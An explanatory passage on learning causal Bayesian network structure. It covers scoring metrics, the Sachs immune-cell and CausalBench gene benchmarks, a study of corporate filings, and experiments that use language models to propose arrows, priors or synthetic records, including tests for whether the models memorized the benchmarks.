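Spirtes and colleagues explain that a DAG can have a statistical interpretation or a causal one. In the statistical interpretation, the arrows show how to multiply the tables, and any graph in the equivalence class works equally well. In the causal interpretation, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y while everything else stays fixed. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish between P(Y | X), the probability of Y after observing X, and P(Y | do(X)), its probability after someone sets X. They note that the product of the tables contains only the statistical information.

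Both versions of the loan network predict that an applicant from outside the poor areas has a 70% chance of approval. Their predictions differ for an applicant who moves out of a poor area to get a loan, and no record of past applications can show which prediction is right. The chance of approval becomes 70% in the original network but stays at the overall rate of 54% in the reversed network, where the move has no effect on the decision.

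The reading that an inspector needs therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Reading needed |
|---|---|
| How likely is this applicant to get a loan? | predictive |
| Which variables are enough to make that prediction? | predictive |
| Do new records show the independences that the graph implies? | predictive |
| Would a different address have changed the decision? | causal |
| Does group affect approval through the area? | causal |
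| Would removing address from the form reduce the gap? | causal |

Accurate predictions are evidence for the first three kinds of answer but not for the last three. An auditor of the bank's program can still test the arrows that lead into the decision. The program reads the form before it decides, so the direction of these arrows is clear, and the auditor can intervene by resubmitting an altered form. Resubmitting forms can't test the arrow from group to area, because that arrow describes the applicants rather than the program.

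## How often are learned structures right on real data?

On real data, good programs have usually found some true arrows among many doubtful ones, and simple measures of association have often done as well. The same programs can recover most of the arrows from simulated data, where researchers know the true graph. Researchers do not know the true graph for real data, so they compare the learned one with textbooks, expert judgement or new experiments, all of which can be wrong or incomplete.

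### Marking a graph

Pearl's pavement network has five arrows. Suppose a program also returns five, of which three are right (season → rain, rain → wet and wet → slippery), one is backwards (sprinkler → season) and one is false (season → wet). It misses sprinkler → wet. The structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to correct the graph, which is three here. Precision is the share of the returned arrows that are right, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the program found. Both are 3/5. F1, a common summary, averages the two so that the result is low if either is low.

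The Hamming distance favors programs that propose few arrows. A graph with no arrows has a distance of only five from the pavement network, and a program that proposed many could easily do worse. Precision and recall show that an empty graph has found nothing, but they can unfairly penalize a program for getting a direction wrong. Passive records cannot show that sprinkler → season is backwards, for example, because the equivalence class leaves that edge undirected. Some researchers therefore compare edges without their directions, or whole equivalence classes.

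Another measure, the structural intervention distance, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which someone using the learned graph would miscalculate the effect of changing the first variable on the second. An extra arrow often leaves this count unchanged, but a reversed arrow can raise it by several pairs.

Some programs give every possible arrow a strength instead of returning one graph. AUROC is the chance that such a program ranks a random true arrow above a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When true arrows are rare, AUROC can be high even though most of the top-ranked arrows are false. If 1,000 of the 270,920 possible arrows among 521 genes are true, and a program scatters these evenly through the top 5% of its ranking, its AUROC is about 0.98, but only 7% of the arrows in that top 5% are true.

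Researchers with enough experimental data can leave some of it out of training and use it to test the learned structure. An arrow from A to B implies that changing A will change B. This test needs no reference graph, but it can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. A false arrow from sprinkler to slippery would pass, because turning on the sprinkler makes the pavement slippery by making it wet.

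### Eleven molecules in immune cells

The standard real-data example comes from biology. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) measured 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells under nine conditions, most of which included a chemical that activates or blocks a particular molecule. Their program searched for high-scoring Bayesian networks by changing one arrow at a time. They kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of 500 good networks.

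The learned graph had 17 arrows. Fifteen matched connections that biologists considered well established, although one of these pointed the wrong way. The other two had some support in earlier publications. The program missed three established connections. Counting only established connections with the right direction as correct, precision was 14 out of 17 (82%) and recall was 14 out of 18 (78%). The program also left out unnecessary arrows. For example, Raf affects Erk through Mek, and the graph shows Raf → Mek → Erk with no direct arrow from Raf to Erk.

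Sachs and colleagues then tested a prediction about Erk, which none of their chemicals had acted on directly. The graph had an arrow from Erk to Akt but no path from Erk to a molecule called PKA, so suppressing Erk should change Akt but not PKA. Someone relying on correlation alone would have expected both to change, because Erk and PKA were correlated too. When they suppressed one form of Erk, Erk1, in new cells, Akt activity fell sharply (p = 0.00009) and PKA activity did not change detectably (p = 0.28). This is good evidence for one arrow, though suppressing the other form, Erk2, had no effect on Akt, and a study of colon cancer cells had already reported the link.

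The result depended on the amount and kind of data. With 1,200 cells and no interventions, the program found only ten edges and could not direct any of them. Eight of the ten had support in the literature. Cutting the full set of 5,400 cells to 420 made the graph less accurate by 11 arrows. Averaging over groups of cells, as older laboratory methods do, made it less accurate by another five.

The criteria for counting an arrow as correct were somewhat generous. A "reported" arrow needed only one supporting publication, and one of those publications was based on rat heart cells. Several other arrows counted as correct because they could represent indirect effects through unmeasured molecules. That is a reasonable way to read a biological graph, but it means that not every arrow can be taken as a direct chemical reaction.

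### Doubts about the answer key

Hundreds of later studies have used these cells as a test and treated the textbook network as the correct answer. But according to *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021), the versions of that network that researchers use often differ by one or two arrows, and the biologists' own version contains a loop, which no Bayesian network can represent. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses a version with 20 arrows and lists further doubts, including whether the chemicals acted only on their intended targets and whether unmeasured molecules influence several of the measured ones.

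The data also seem to conflict with the textbooks in places. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) reports signs of feedback between Raf and Mek, and points out that if Mek affects Erk, as biologists believe, the measurements violate faithfulness. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) tested four links on which the textbook network and the graph learned in 2005 differ. For three of these links, neither its own test nor three other tests supported the textbook.

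Newer programs have not matched the original result when scored against such a reference. In *PACER* (2026), Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues compared many methods on a version of the reference with 17 arrows, so an empty graph would have a Hamming distance of 17. Since 11 variables have 110 possible arrows, an arrow drawn at random would be right about 15% of the time. The table shows some of their results. DCDI is a neural-network relative of NOTEARS that uses interventions, CAM puts the variables in order before choosing parents, and PACER learns a probability for each ordering and each arrow.

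| Method | Interventions used | Arrows returned | Correct | Hamming distance | Wrong effects, out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | no | 6 | 2 | 16 | 57 |
| PACER | no | 25 | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| DCDI-G | yes | 40 | 6 | 36 | 43 |
| CAM | yes | 46 | 12 | 35 | 20 |
| PACER | yes | 24 | 10 | 19 | 31 |

How the methods rank depends heavily on the measure. NOTEARS has the lowest Hamming distance of all the methods tested, but only two of its arrows are correct. CAM has twice the Hamming distance of an empty graph, but it gets the most effects right. DCDI's precision is 15%, the same as guessing. PACER's precision with interventions is 42%, well above chance, but more than half of its arrows still disagree with the reference.

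Interventions helped PACER only slightly here. *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* reports that they did not help its program at all on the same cells. That program reached an AUROC of 0.65, and the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.30, roughly twice what guessing would give. Interventions probably helped so little because the chemicals do not act on the measured quantities in the simple way most programs assume.

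### What noise does

Errors in the records can create false edges as well as hide real ones. In the fictitious loan example, group affects the decision only through area, so the two groups have equal approval rates within each kind of area. Suppose a clerk records the wrong kind of area for one applicant in ten. Among applicants recorded as coming from a poor area, about 93% of group A but only 69% of group B actually do, so the groups' approval rates are about 33% and 42%. With enough records, a program would detect this gap and add an edge between group and decision, which an auditor could mistake for direct discrimination. Adding more records with the same error rate would only strengthen the apparent evidence for this edge.

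In *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (2021), Anthony Constantinou and colleagues simulated records from known networks, then deleted values, replaced some with wrong ones, merged categories or hid whole variables. They ran 15 algorithms, which produced about 10,000 graphs, and estimated that tests on clean simulated data overstate real-world accuracy by 10% to more than 50%. Score-based methods generally did better than those based on independence tests, but a graph with a higher score was not always closer to the true graph.

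Those figures apply to the algorithms of the time, but newer ones are also sensitive to noise. In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) simulated cells in which experimenters turn down one gene at a time. With ten genes and clean measurements, the best methods were DCDI and AVICI, a neural network trained on many simulated datasets to infer a graph directly. Both scored about 0.9 out of 1 on a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. When Sprengel and Velten added the kind of noise that real instruments produce, both methods fell behind GIES, a version of GES that uses interventions. GIES still had 75% precision and 92% recall.

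With 40 genes and the same noise, the best method was Mean Difference, which hardly counts as structure learning. It draws an arrow from gene A to gene B if turning down A changes the average activity of B enough. It cannot separate direct from indirect effects, so it would not find the true graph even with perfect data, but noise does little to worsen its results.

A user who knew the amount of measurement noise could allow for it, but the amount is unknown for the immune cells because nobody measured the same cells twice. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) tried a range of noise levels on these data and found that the learned graph lost more structure as the assumed noise increased, so the number of arrows depends partly on a guess about the instrument's noise.

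### CausalBench

Modern gene experiments provide far more interventions than the 2005 study had. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) turns two of these experiments into a public test with more than 200,000 measurements of cells under intervention. In each of these cells, experimenters turned down one chosen gene, then measured the activity of many genes. The test covers 622 genes in one human cell line, K562, and 383 in another, RPE1.

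Nobody knows the true graph for either cell line, so Chevalley and colleagues held back a fifth of the cells to test the learned graphs. For each arrow from gene A to gene B in a learned graph, they compared B's activity in cells where A had been turned down with its activity in untreated cells. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values would have to shift to match the other. A higher average distance means that the arrows point to stronger effects. They also sampled pairs with no path from A to B in the learned graph and calculated the false omission rate, which is the share of these pairs where turning down A still changed B. A lower rate is better.

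Each measure has a weakness. A program can raise its average distance by returning only a few strong effects. The false omission rate stays near 5% even for a perfect graph, because the significance test gives false alarms at that rate. Chevalley and colleagues also compared the graphs with databases of known interactions, but these cover well-studied genes better, and an interaction missing from them may still be real.

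The programs given data from interventions did not clearly outperform those given only data from untreated cells, although in theory they should have done so easily. GIES was no better than GES, but one version of DCDI did find strong effects. The best program overall on K562 was GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others and is not based on causal theory. The best on RPE1 was the deliberately simple program by Reisach and colleagues that sorts variables by variance.

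The number of genes was part of the problem. Most of the causal methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided them into groups, learned a graph for each group and merged the graphs. A gene in one group can then act as a hidden common cause of genes in another. Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, and many measurements are zero, which violates the assumption of bell-shaped noise that some methods make. The result shows that these programs gained little from the interventions under these conditions, not that interventions contain little information.

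### Later results on genes

*The CausalBench challenge* (2023) reports that a public contest soon produced several programs, including Mean Difference, that did improve with more interventions. But Mean Difference has an advantage in this test. It looks for pairs in which turning down one gene changes another, and the Wasserstein distance measures almost the same thing in other cells from the same experiment. A high score therefore shows that the effects are repeatable, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the arrows are direct.

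The contest's winning method started from correlations. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version by the same developers. This version provisionally labels the more strongly correlated pairs of genes as interactions, trains a classifier to recognise interactions from the genes' activity before and after interventions, and uses the classifier's answers to correct the labels. When it was given data from all the interventions, 99.5% of its top 1,000 pairs in K562 showed a significant effect when tested on new cells.

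It did less well against databases of known interactions. Of its top 5,000 pairs, 67% were known interactions in K562 and 27% in RPE1, but these were only 6% and 13% of all the known interactions. Recall in K562 was low partly because the list was short. The figures imply about 52,000 known interactions, and 5,000 pairs could cover at most a tenth of them. Song and colleagues found that Mean Difference did worse than their method against the databases, although it scored slightly higher on the statistical test in K562. A ranked list of pairs is also not a Bayesian network, because it has no probability tables and may contain loops.

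PACER does produce a DAG and can process all the genes together. Viñas Torné and colleagues ran it on CausalBench with an extra rule that only transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, may regulate other genes. The table gives results from their comparison, with the faster version of PACER.

| Method | Effect strength, K562 | Effect strength, RPE1 | False omissions, K562 | False omissions, RPE1 |
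|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | 0.163 | 0.145 | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| GIES | 0.152 | 0.144 | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 0.194 | 18.4% | 14.2% |
| Sorting by variance | 0.161 | 0.157 | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| PACER with the extra rule | 0.183 | 0.213 | 19.0% | 14.8% |

PACER tied with DCDI-G on effect strength in K562 and beat it in RPE1. In K562, PACER took under a minute, while DCDI-G took almost six hours. Without the extra rule, this version of PACER scored only 0.153 in K562, which means much of its success there came from biological knowledge rather than the data. Sorting by variance still missed the fewest effects in both cell lines.

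Sprengel and Velten also applied their six methods to real melanoma cells, but the good results from their simulations did not carry over. Mean Difference usually scored highest, while several causal methods were close to random on some sets of genes. For 40 genes chosen for their good data, the two most similar graphs, both from versions of DCDI, shared 28% of their combined arrows. For all 221 genes, no two graphs shared more than 5%. When two graphs barely overlap, at least one of them must be mostly wrong about the direct effects.

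Han and colleagues calculated their arrow probabilities separately from two experiments on K562 cells, and the logarithms of the two sets had a correlation of 0.57. This is encouraging because it suggests that the method detects something stable in the cells, although both experiments could share the same bias. Replacing laboratory interventions with computer predictions seems less promising. Alwani and Wang fed the predictions of four neural networks into four causal discovery programs, and concluded in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* that the predictions exaggerate effects and make the true network harder to recover.

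### A test on 2,901 companies

Business records are a harder case, because nobody designs the interventions. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. They extracted 71 types of corporate action from the forms on which companies report major events, such as acquisitions, new debts and changes of directors. The outcomes were 11 items from the companies' accounts, including revenue, equity and cash flows.

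Three annotators, who did not see the data, judged whether each action affects each item directly, meaning without passing through another recorded variable. After a financial expert helped settle disagreements, 222 pairs were direct, 429 were not direct and 130 were uncertain. The scores exclude the uncertain pairs.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues calculated AUROC within each action. For example, if an acquisition directly affects equity but not revenue, a program gets credit for ranking equity higher. Scoring each action separately prevents common actions from getting higher scores just because they have more data. But some items are easy to guess. Ranking each item by how many other actions directly affect it, without using the companies' data, would score 0.860, better than any method in the study. The researchers therefore also ranked the actions within each item, which reduces that guess's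 score to 0.5.

They then compared six discovery methods with two simple baselines, cross-correlation and the event average. Cross-correlation measures how closely an action is associated with an item one to four quarters later, without separating direct from indirect effects. The event average is the mean change in an item after an action. The "gain over shifted data" is how much a method's score within actions exceeds its score after the researchers moved each company's actions by at least five quarters, which should remove the real effects.

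| Method | AUROC within action | Gain over shifted data | AUROC within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM for repeated records | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+, a relative of PC | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Granger test (does the past of one variable help to predict another?) | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD, a neural Granger method | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
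| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| Event average | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |

No discovery method matched cross-correlation on any of the three measures. LiNGAM scored 0.700, but it scored 0.643 even on the shifted data, and it was no better than guessing within items. Cross-correlation's lead is clearest within actions. Within items, its 90% interval (0.585 to 0.698) overlaps with the Granger test's, so their order there is uncertain.

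The researchers chose each discovery method's settings by how well its output matched the annotators' labels, so the scores are upper bounds for the settings tried. The baselines had the same advantage. However, PCMCI+ was too slow to tune fully and could hold at most two variables fixed at a time, so its score reflects what a user could feasibly run on this dataset rather than the best the algorithm could do.

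### Why the companies were hard to read

The data do contain some information about the labels. A basic test comparing companies that took an action with those that did not scored 0.658 within actions, and it did not score as high on any of thousands of shuffled versions of the data. So Jonnalagedda and colleagues looked for the features of the data that limited the discovery methods.

Many actions are rare, which makes their effects hard to detect, and a program must detect an effect before it can learn that the effect is direct. The median action occurred 620 times, in 0.7% of all company-quarters, and the rarest only 24 times. The researchers added artificial effects to the real data to find out how many occurrences a program needs to detect an effect. With 200 occurrences, the basic test found an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation only 47% of the time. It needed about 752 occurrences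 to find an effect of that size 80% of the time. Forty of the 71 actions occurred fewer than 752 times, and these accounted for 132 of the 222 direct pairs.

A few extreme values also dominate the accounts. Even after the researchers capped the highest and lowest 1% of values, the most extreme 1% of rows still made up between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares. Any method that minimises squared errors will mostly fit those rows.

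Balance-sheet items and revenue also change slowly. A company with high revenue in one quarter usually has high revenue in the next, so 31 quarters from the same company provide much less information than 31 independent records. For some items, the 89,931 company-quarters were equivalent to only about 3,600 independent observations. Persistence can also make unrelated series appear connected, because two slowly drifting series often move together. Companies tend to take several actions at once, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. The median action shared its quarter with another in 89% of cases.

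In a further experiment, the researchers gave the program each item's parents from the annotators' graph, so it did not have to find them. In theory, once the program holds those parents fixed, an action that does not directly affect the item should be independent of it. For items such as revenue and cash flows, this should have made the direct pairs stand out. Instead, AUROC within actions fell from 0.647 to 0.533 in the unscaled data. Between 64% and 83% of the detectable associations that should have vanished remained, depending on how the researchers prepared the data.

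Either the graph lacks some parents, there are hidden common causes, or the tests cannot remove the influences they are supposed to. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a better search algorithm would not be enough, because the expected pattern of independences did not appear even with the experts' own graph.

The labels are also uncertain, because they record whether an accounting mechanism is plausible, and no experiment confirmed the effects. All three annotators agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs that were not direct, but on only 95 of the 222 direct ones. So a low score may sometimes mean that the program was right and the experts were wrong. Disagreement probably does not explain the whole result, because the basic test scored almost the same, 0.647, on the unanimous pairs alone. The dataset also leaves out companies that failed, merged or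 joined the market during the period. A language model extracted the actions from the filings. In a check of 30 extracted events, the researchers found that it had invented none and put two in the wrong category.

### Systems with a known design

Some systems avoid the argument about labels because their physical structure is known. An engineer knows how a machine is wired, and a map shows which way a river flows, so conditions at an upstream gauge can affect those at a downstream one but not the reverse. Jonnalagedda and colleagues mention benchmarks based on rivers, climate models and industrial plants. Another such system is the light tunnel, where Jahn and colleagues' version of PC left more directions undecided but produced fewer false arrows.

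Such systems are a fair test of whether an algorithm works when conditions suit it. Their variables are continuous, instruments record them often, and the mechanisms stay the same over time. Company accounts have none of these advantages, and many medical records have few. Success with data from a river or a light tunnel is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do on loan applications.

In biology, researchers can sometimes test an arrow with a new experiment, as they did for Erk and Akt. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* did this for signals in four cancer cell lines under eight conditions each. It used dynamic Bayesian networks, which give each variable a separate node at each time point, so a feedback loop becomes a series of arrows forward in time. The program started from a network of known biology and learned networks with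 49 arrows on average, about 40% of which were not in the starting network. Laboratory experiments supported several of the study's new hypotheses.

These confirmations show that structure learning can lead scientists to real effects they had not established before. But the confirmations do not show how often learned arrows are right, because researchers choose which arrows to test and prefer the plausible ones. To estimate the precision of a learned graph, experimenters would have to test a random sample of its arrows and block the indirect routes for each one.

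## Can language models help to build the network?

Programs that learn structure from data usually don't use the names of the variables. If someone renamed "area" and "decision" as "X2" and "X3", PC would run the same tests and return the same graph. A person relies heavily on the names, because they connect the table to what the person already knows. Such knowledge could help, since data often don't determine the direction of an arrow and small samples leave edges uncertain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of which describes causes and effects, so researchers have started asking them which arrows to draw.

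### Fixed rules from experts

Since the 1990s, users have been able to require or forbid particular arrows, and one such rule can determine the direction of several edges. Suppose PC has found the edges group – area – decision in the loan example but no directions. A user forbids any arrow into group, since nothing else in the records can change it. The edge between group and area must then point to area. PC points the other edge to decision, because an arrow from decision to area would create a new collider.

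Experts often disagree about which arrows to draw. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease that combines the views of five specialists and keeps any arrow that at least two of them drew. If a user turns a doubtful opinion into a fixed rule, data cannot correct it.

### Asking a model for arrows

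The simplest way to use a language model is to ask, for each pair of variables, whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither. Eleven variables make 55 pairs, but 63 make 1,953, and Srivastava and colleagues found the method too expensive for a graph of that size. Another method, which needs fewer questions, is to ask which variables a given one affects, then ask the same about each of those. A user can also ask for the whole graph at once.

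Language models have trouble telling direct effects from indirect ones. In Pearl's pavement network, a model asked whether the season affects slipperiness could reasonably answer "yes", but the graph has no arrow between them because the effect is indirect. On three graphs that Srivastava and colleagues tested, asking about pairs of variables produced arrows that were right only 17% to 26% of the time. Moving from variable to variable raised the share of correct arrows to 90% on one graph and 69% on another, but only to 25% on the third.

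Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, compared language models with data on 26 published networks of 8 to 70 variables. They collected 18 graphs per network from three inexpensive models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran PC, a version of GES and a hill-climbing program on 10,000 simulated records. They then averaged the two sources with equal weight and added the most probable arrows first, skipping any that would close a loop.

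The algorithms found 80% of the true edges and the language models 60%. But the language models got the direction right for 96% of the edges they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. When the data left a direction undecided, the program followed alphabetical order, so some of the algorithms' correct directions were luck. The average F1 was 0.66 for the algorithms, 0.57 for the language models and 0.76 for the combination, which beat the better of the two in 22 of the 26 networks.

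The algorithms and the language models also made different mistakes. Of the algorithms' false arrows, 60% were reversed, compared with 7% of the models'. Another 31% of the models' false arrows represented indirect effects, and 30% joined variables that shared a cause. The records were clean and complete, which favours the algorithms.

### A prior that data can overrule

Equal weighting gives the model as much say against a million records as against a thousand. A prior avoids this. In logarithms, the earlier formula for the posterior over graphs is:

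log P(G | data) = log P(data | G) + log P(G) + constant

The first term on the right is a score such as BDeu, in which the evidence for an edge grows with the number of records. The prior, log P(G), stays the same size, so enough evidence can outweigh it.

Xu and Corter (2026), in *KG-SoftMAP*, take the prior from a knowledge graph, which here is a list of arrows with a confidence w between 0 and 1 for each. An expert or a language model can supply the list. Every arrow in G then changes the total by

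ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = −4.6 + 6.0 × w

Here θ is the arrow's probability before anyone sees the data. It is 0.01 for an arrow that is not on the list and 0.8 for one listed with full confidence. The table applies this to the earlier examples of A and B, with BIC as the score. The program adds A → B when the total is positive.

| Prior for A → B | A and B match in 60 of 100 records | A and B match in 80 of 100 records |
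|---|---|---|
| No prior | −0.3 | +17.0 |
| Listed, confidence 1 | +1.1 | +18.4 |
| Listed, confidence 0.5 | −1.9 | +15.4 |
| Not listed | −4.9 | +12.4 |

When the evidence is weak, the prior determines whether the program adds the arrow, but when the evidence is strong, the program adds it whatever the list contains. In this example, the prior also determines the arrow's direction, because both directions get the same score from the data. If the list contains A → B with full confidence but not B → A, then A → B scores six points more, which makes it about 400 times as probable. If that direction is wrong, no number of records can correct it.

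Xu and Corter tested the method on 1,000 simulated records with most of the entries deleted, as when each student answers only a few exam questions. If 5% of the entries remain, two given variables appear together in only two or three records. In the main test, the method's F1 reached 0.97 when 40% of the entries remained, while no method without a prior exceeded 0.48. Xu and Corter made the method's prior by adding some noise to the true graph, so the result shows how much good knowledge would help but leaves open whether anyone could obtain it.

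They also ran a fairer test, in which a language model saw only paraphrased descriptions of the variables and not the network's name. The table gives F1 scores for the networks Asia (lung disease), Sachs (signalling molecules in immune cells) and Child (heart disease in newborns). The second column is calculated from the precision and recall of the model's own list of arrows.

| Network | Language model's list alone | With 20% of entries | With 40% of entries | No prior, 40% of entries |
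|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Sachs | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Child | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The prior clearly helped. But even with 40% of the entries, the learned graphs were hardly more accurate than the language model's lists, and with 20% they were less accurate. The records contributed little to the arrows, but they still supplied the probabilities.

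A bad prior can also make the learned network less accurate. When Xu and Corter supplied a high-confidence list with no true arrows, the average Hamming distance was 28.6, compared with 16.9 without a prior. Data can in principle outweigh a prior, but these datasets were too sparse.

### Synthetic records

In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) had a language model generate imaginary records instead of arrows. For a network about tuberculosis, the model fills in a patient's age group, gender, location, type of disease and treatment outcome. The program then erases one value, shuffles the others and has the model fill the gap again. After many rounds, the records reflect which values are likely to occur together, according to the model. The method adapts Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that also redraws one variable at a time.

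The program adds the two scores:

total = score on real records + γ × score on synthetic records

Choi and colleagues used 100 real records and 200 synthetic ones, so γ = 0.5 gives both sets equal weight. They tested four networks from Leonelli's collection with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and estimated a posterior over graphs for each. The table gives the AUROC for the arrows.

| Network | Variables | No language model | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
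|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 5 | 0.825 | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| Disputed1 | 11 | 0.679 | 0.843 | 0.898 |
| ConsequenceCovid | 15 | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.610 |

Only one network improved greatly, and giving the synthetic records twice the weight of the real ones made two networks worse than they were without a language model. The method's score also gives equivalent graphs the same value, whether the records are real or synthetic, so the method can't use language models' main strength, judging direction.

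It also depends on informative variable names. In a dataset about algae, the variables had labels such as "C", "Te" and "Tu", and their only values were "low" and "high". For this dataset, the synthetic records made the learned graph worse. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for regression, where the language model supplies an expected effect for each input. Without the inputs' names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same noncommittal prior every time.

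### Filling in the tables

People can also draw the arrows themselves and have a language model supply the probabilities. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, did this for a provider of Ayurvedic medicine in India that wants more people with diabetes to consult its doctors. They took eight variables and their arrows from health psychology theories. The probability tables needed 99 numbers, too many for most experts to estimate reliably.

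They had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 100 customers, such as a 32-year-old software engineer from Bengaluru, and answer as each of them for every row of every table. For each number, they dropped the highest and lowest 10% of the answers and averaged the rest. This took 8,601 requests and two hours, and cost about $6.

In the finished network, 53% of people have a high intention to consult an Ayurvedic doctor. Among people who feel able to follow the treatment, the share is 84%, but it would be only 54% if an intervention gave everyone that confidence. Most of this difference arises because confident people usually have a favourable attitude already. Among people under strong social influence, 43% have a high intention, compared with 61% when an intervention produces that influence. Rahul and Chowdhury conclude that the provider should work on confidence and community norms together, which would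 raise the share with a high intention by about 15 percentage points.

These figures come from the theories and Gemini's answers, not from patient records. Rahul and Chowdhury describe such answers as a first pass that can't replace real data. Averaging over 100 invented customers removes odd answers but not errors they all share. Adding a second company's model may not help much either, because *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the errors of models from two companies.

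The network is transparent enough for a reader to find a problem in it. The top state of the social variable, "highly influenced", doesn't specify whether friends and family favour Ayurveda or oppose it. Rahul and Chowdhury first assumed that strong influence lowers intention, yet they interpret the 61% as the benefit of gaining the community's support.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Experts have little time, so a program should ask them only the most useful questions. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, start with a sample of graphs that fit the data. For each pair of variables, their program predicts whether an expert would answer A → B, B → A or no arrow, and calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty:

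information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction from each graph)

H is entropy, which is one bit when two answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. Suppose half the graphs contain A → B, the other half contain B → A, and the expert gives the right direction 90% of the time. The average prediction is fifty-fifty, so the first term is 1. Each graph alone predicts one answer with 90% probability, so the second term is 0.47 and the gain is 0.53 bits. If the expert answers A → B, the share of graphs with that arrow rises from 50% to 90%. If the expert could only guess, both terms would be 1, so the gain would be zero and the program would select another question.

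Bonilla and colleagues tried this on 853 of the immune cells from the 2005 study. After 40 questions, the Hamming distance had fallen by about 14. But they simulated the expert by taking answers, with some noise, from the same reference network they used for scoring. Eleven molecules form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover most of them. The test shows that the program uses answers well, but not that biologists could supply them. A language model could take the expert's place, and Kitson and Constantinou suggest asking models only about the edges the data leave uncertain.

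### Do models remember the answers?

Many of these experiments use networks that have been on the web for years. A model might recite such a graph from its training text instead of working it out, and would then do much worse on a new problem. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the name of the ALARM network, and it listed all 37 variables, which nobody could deduce from the name. When they supplied the variables but no arrows, GPT-4 returned every arrow of three small networks, including Asia. This is weaker evidence of memory, because a model could infer the arrow from names such as "smoking" and "lung cancer".

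Other tests suggest that models memorise some networks much better than others. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly but little or nothing of four other networks, including ALARM. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), models recalled many variable names from the Sachs network but few from five others. Model size also matters, since four of five large models in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) named all seven variables of one small benchmark and none of the small models did.

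Srivastava and colleagues therefore argue for testing language models on graphs that scientists published after the models' training ended. They collected four such graphs. The table gives F1 on records with nonlinear relationships. In the last column, PC keeps every edge that the language model proposed, regardless of the statistical tests, and uses the model's directions first.

| Graph | Variables | PC | Language model | PC with language model |
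|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Covid-19 complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The same questioning method scored 0.93 on Asia. Memorization of Asia probably explains part of the drop, but the new graphs are also harder. Asia has eight arrows, most of them common medical knowledge, while the specialists disagreed about Alzheimer's disease. Combining the model with data still beat using either alone on all four graphs, which supports using them together, but every method failed on the largest graph.

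Defenders of language models have tried to rule out recall in several ways. Kitson and Constantinou disguised the names, changing "asia" to "endemic_travel", for example, and found that the models did not help more on networks that were easier to recognise. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the language model that wrote the disguised descriptions had seen the true arrows. A better argument is that their models scored only 0.40 on the Sachs network, which is hard to explain if the models were recalling it. *DMCD* (2026) describes a program that starts from a language model's draft graph. Researchers found no sign of recall when they asked its model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers and to identify the datasets.

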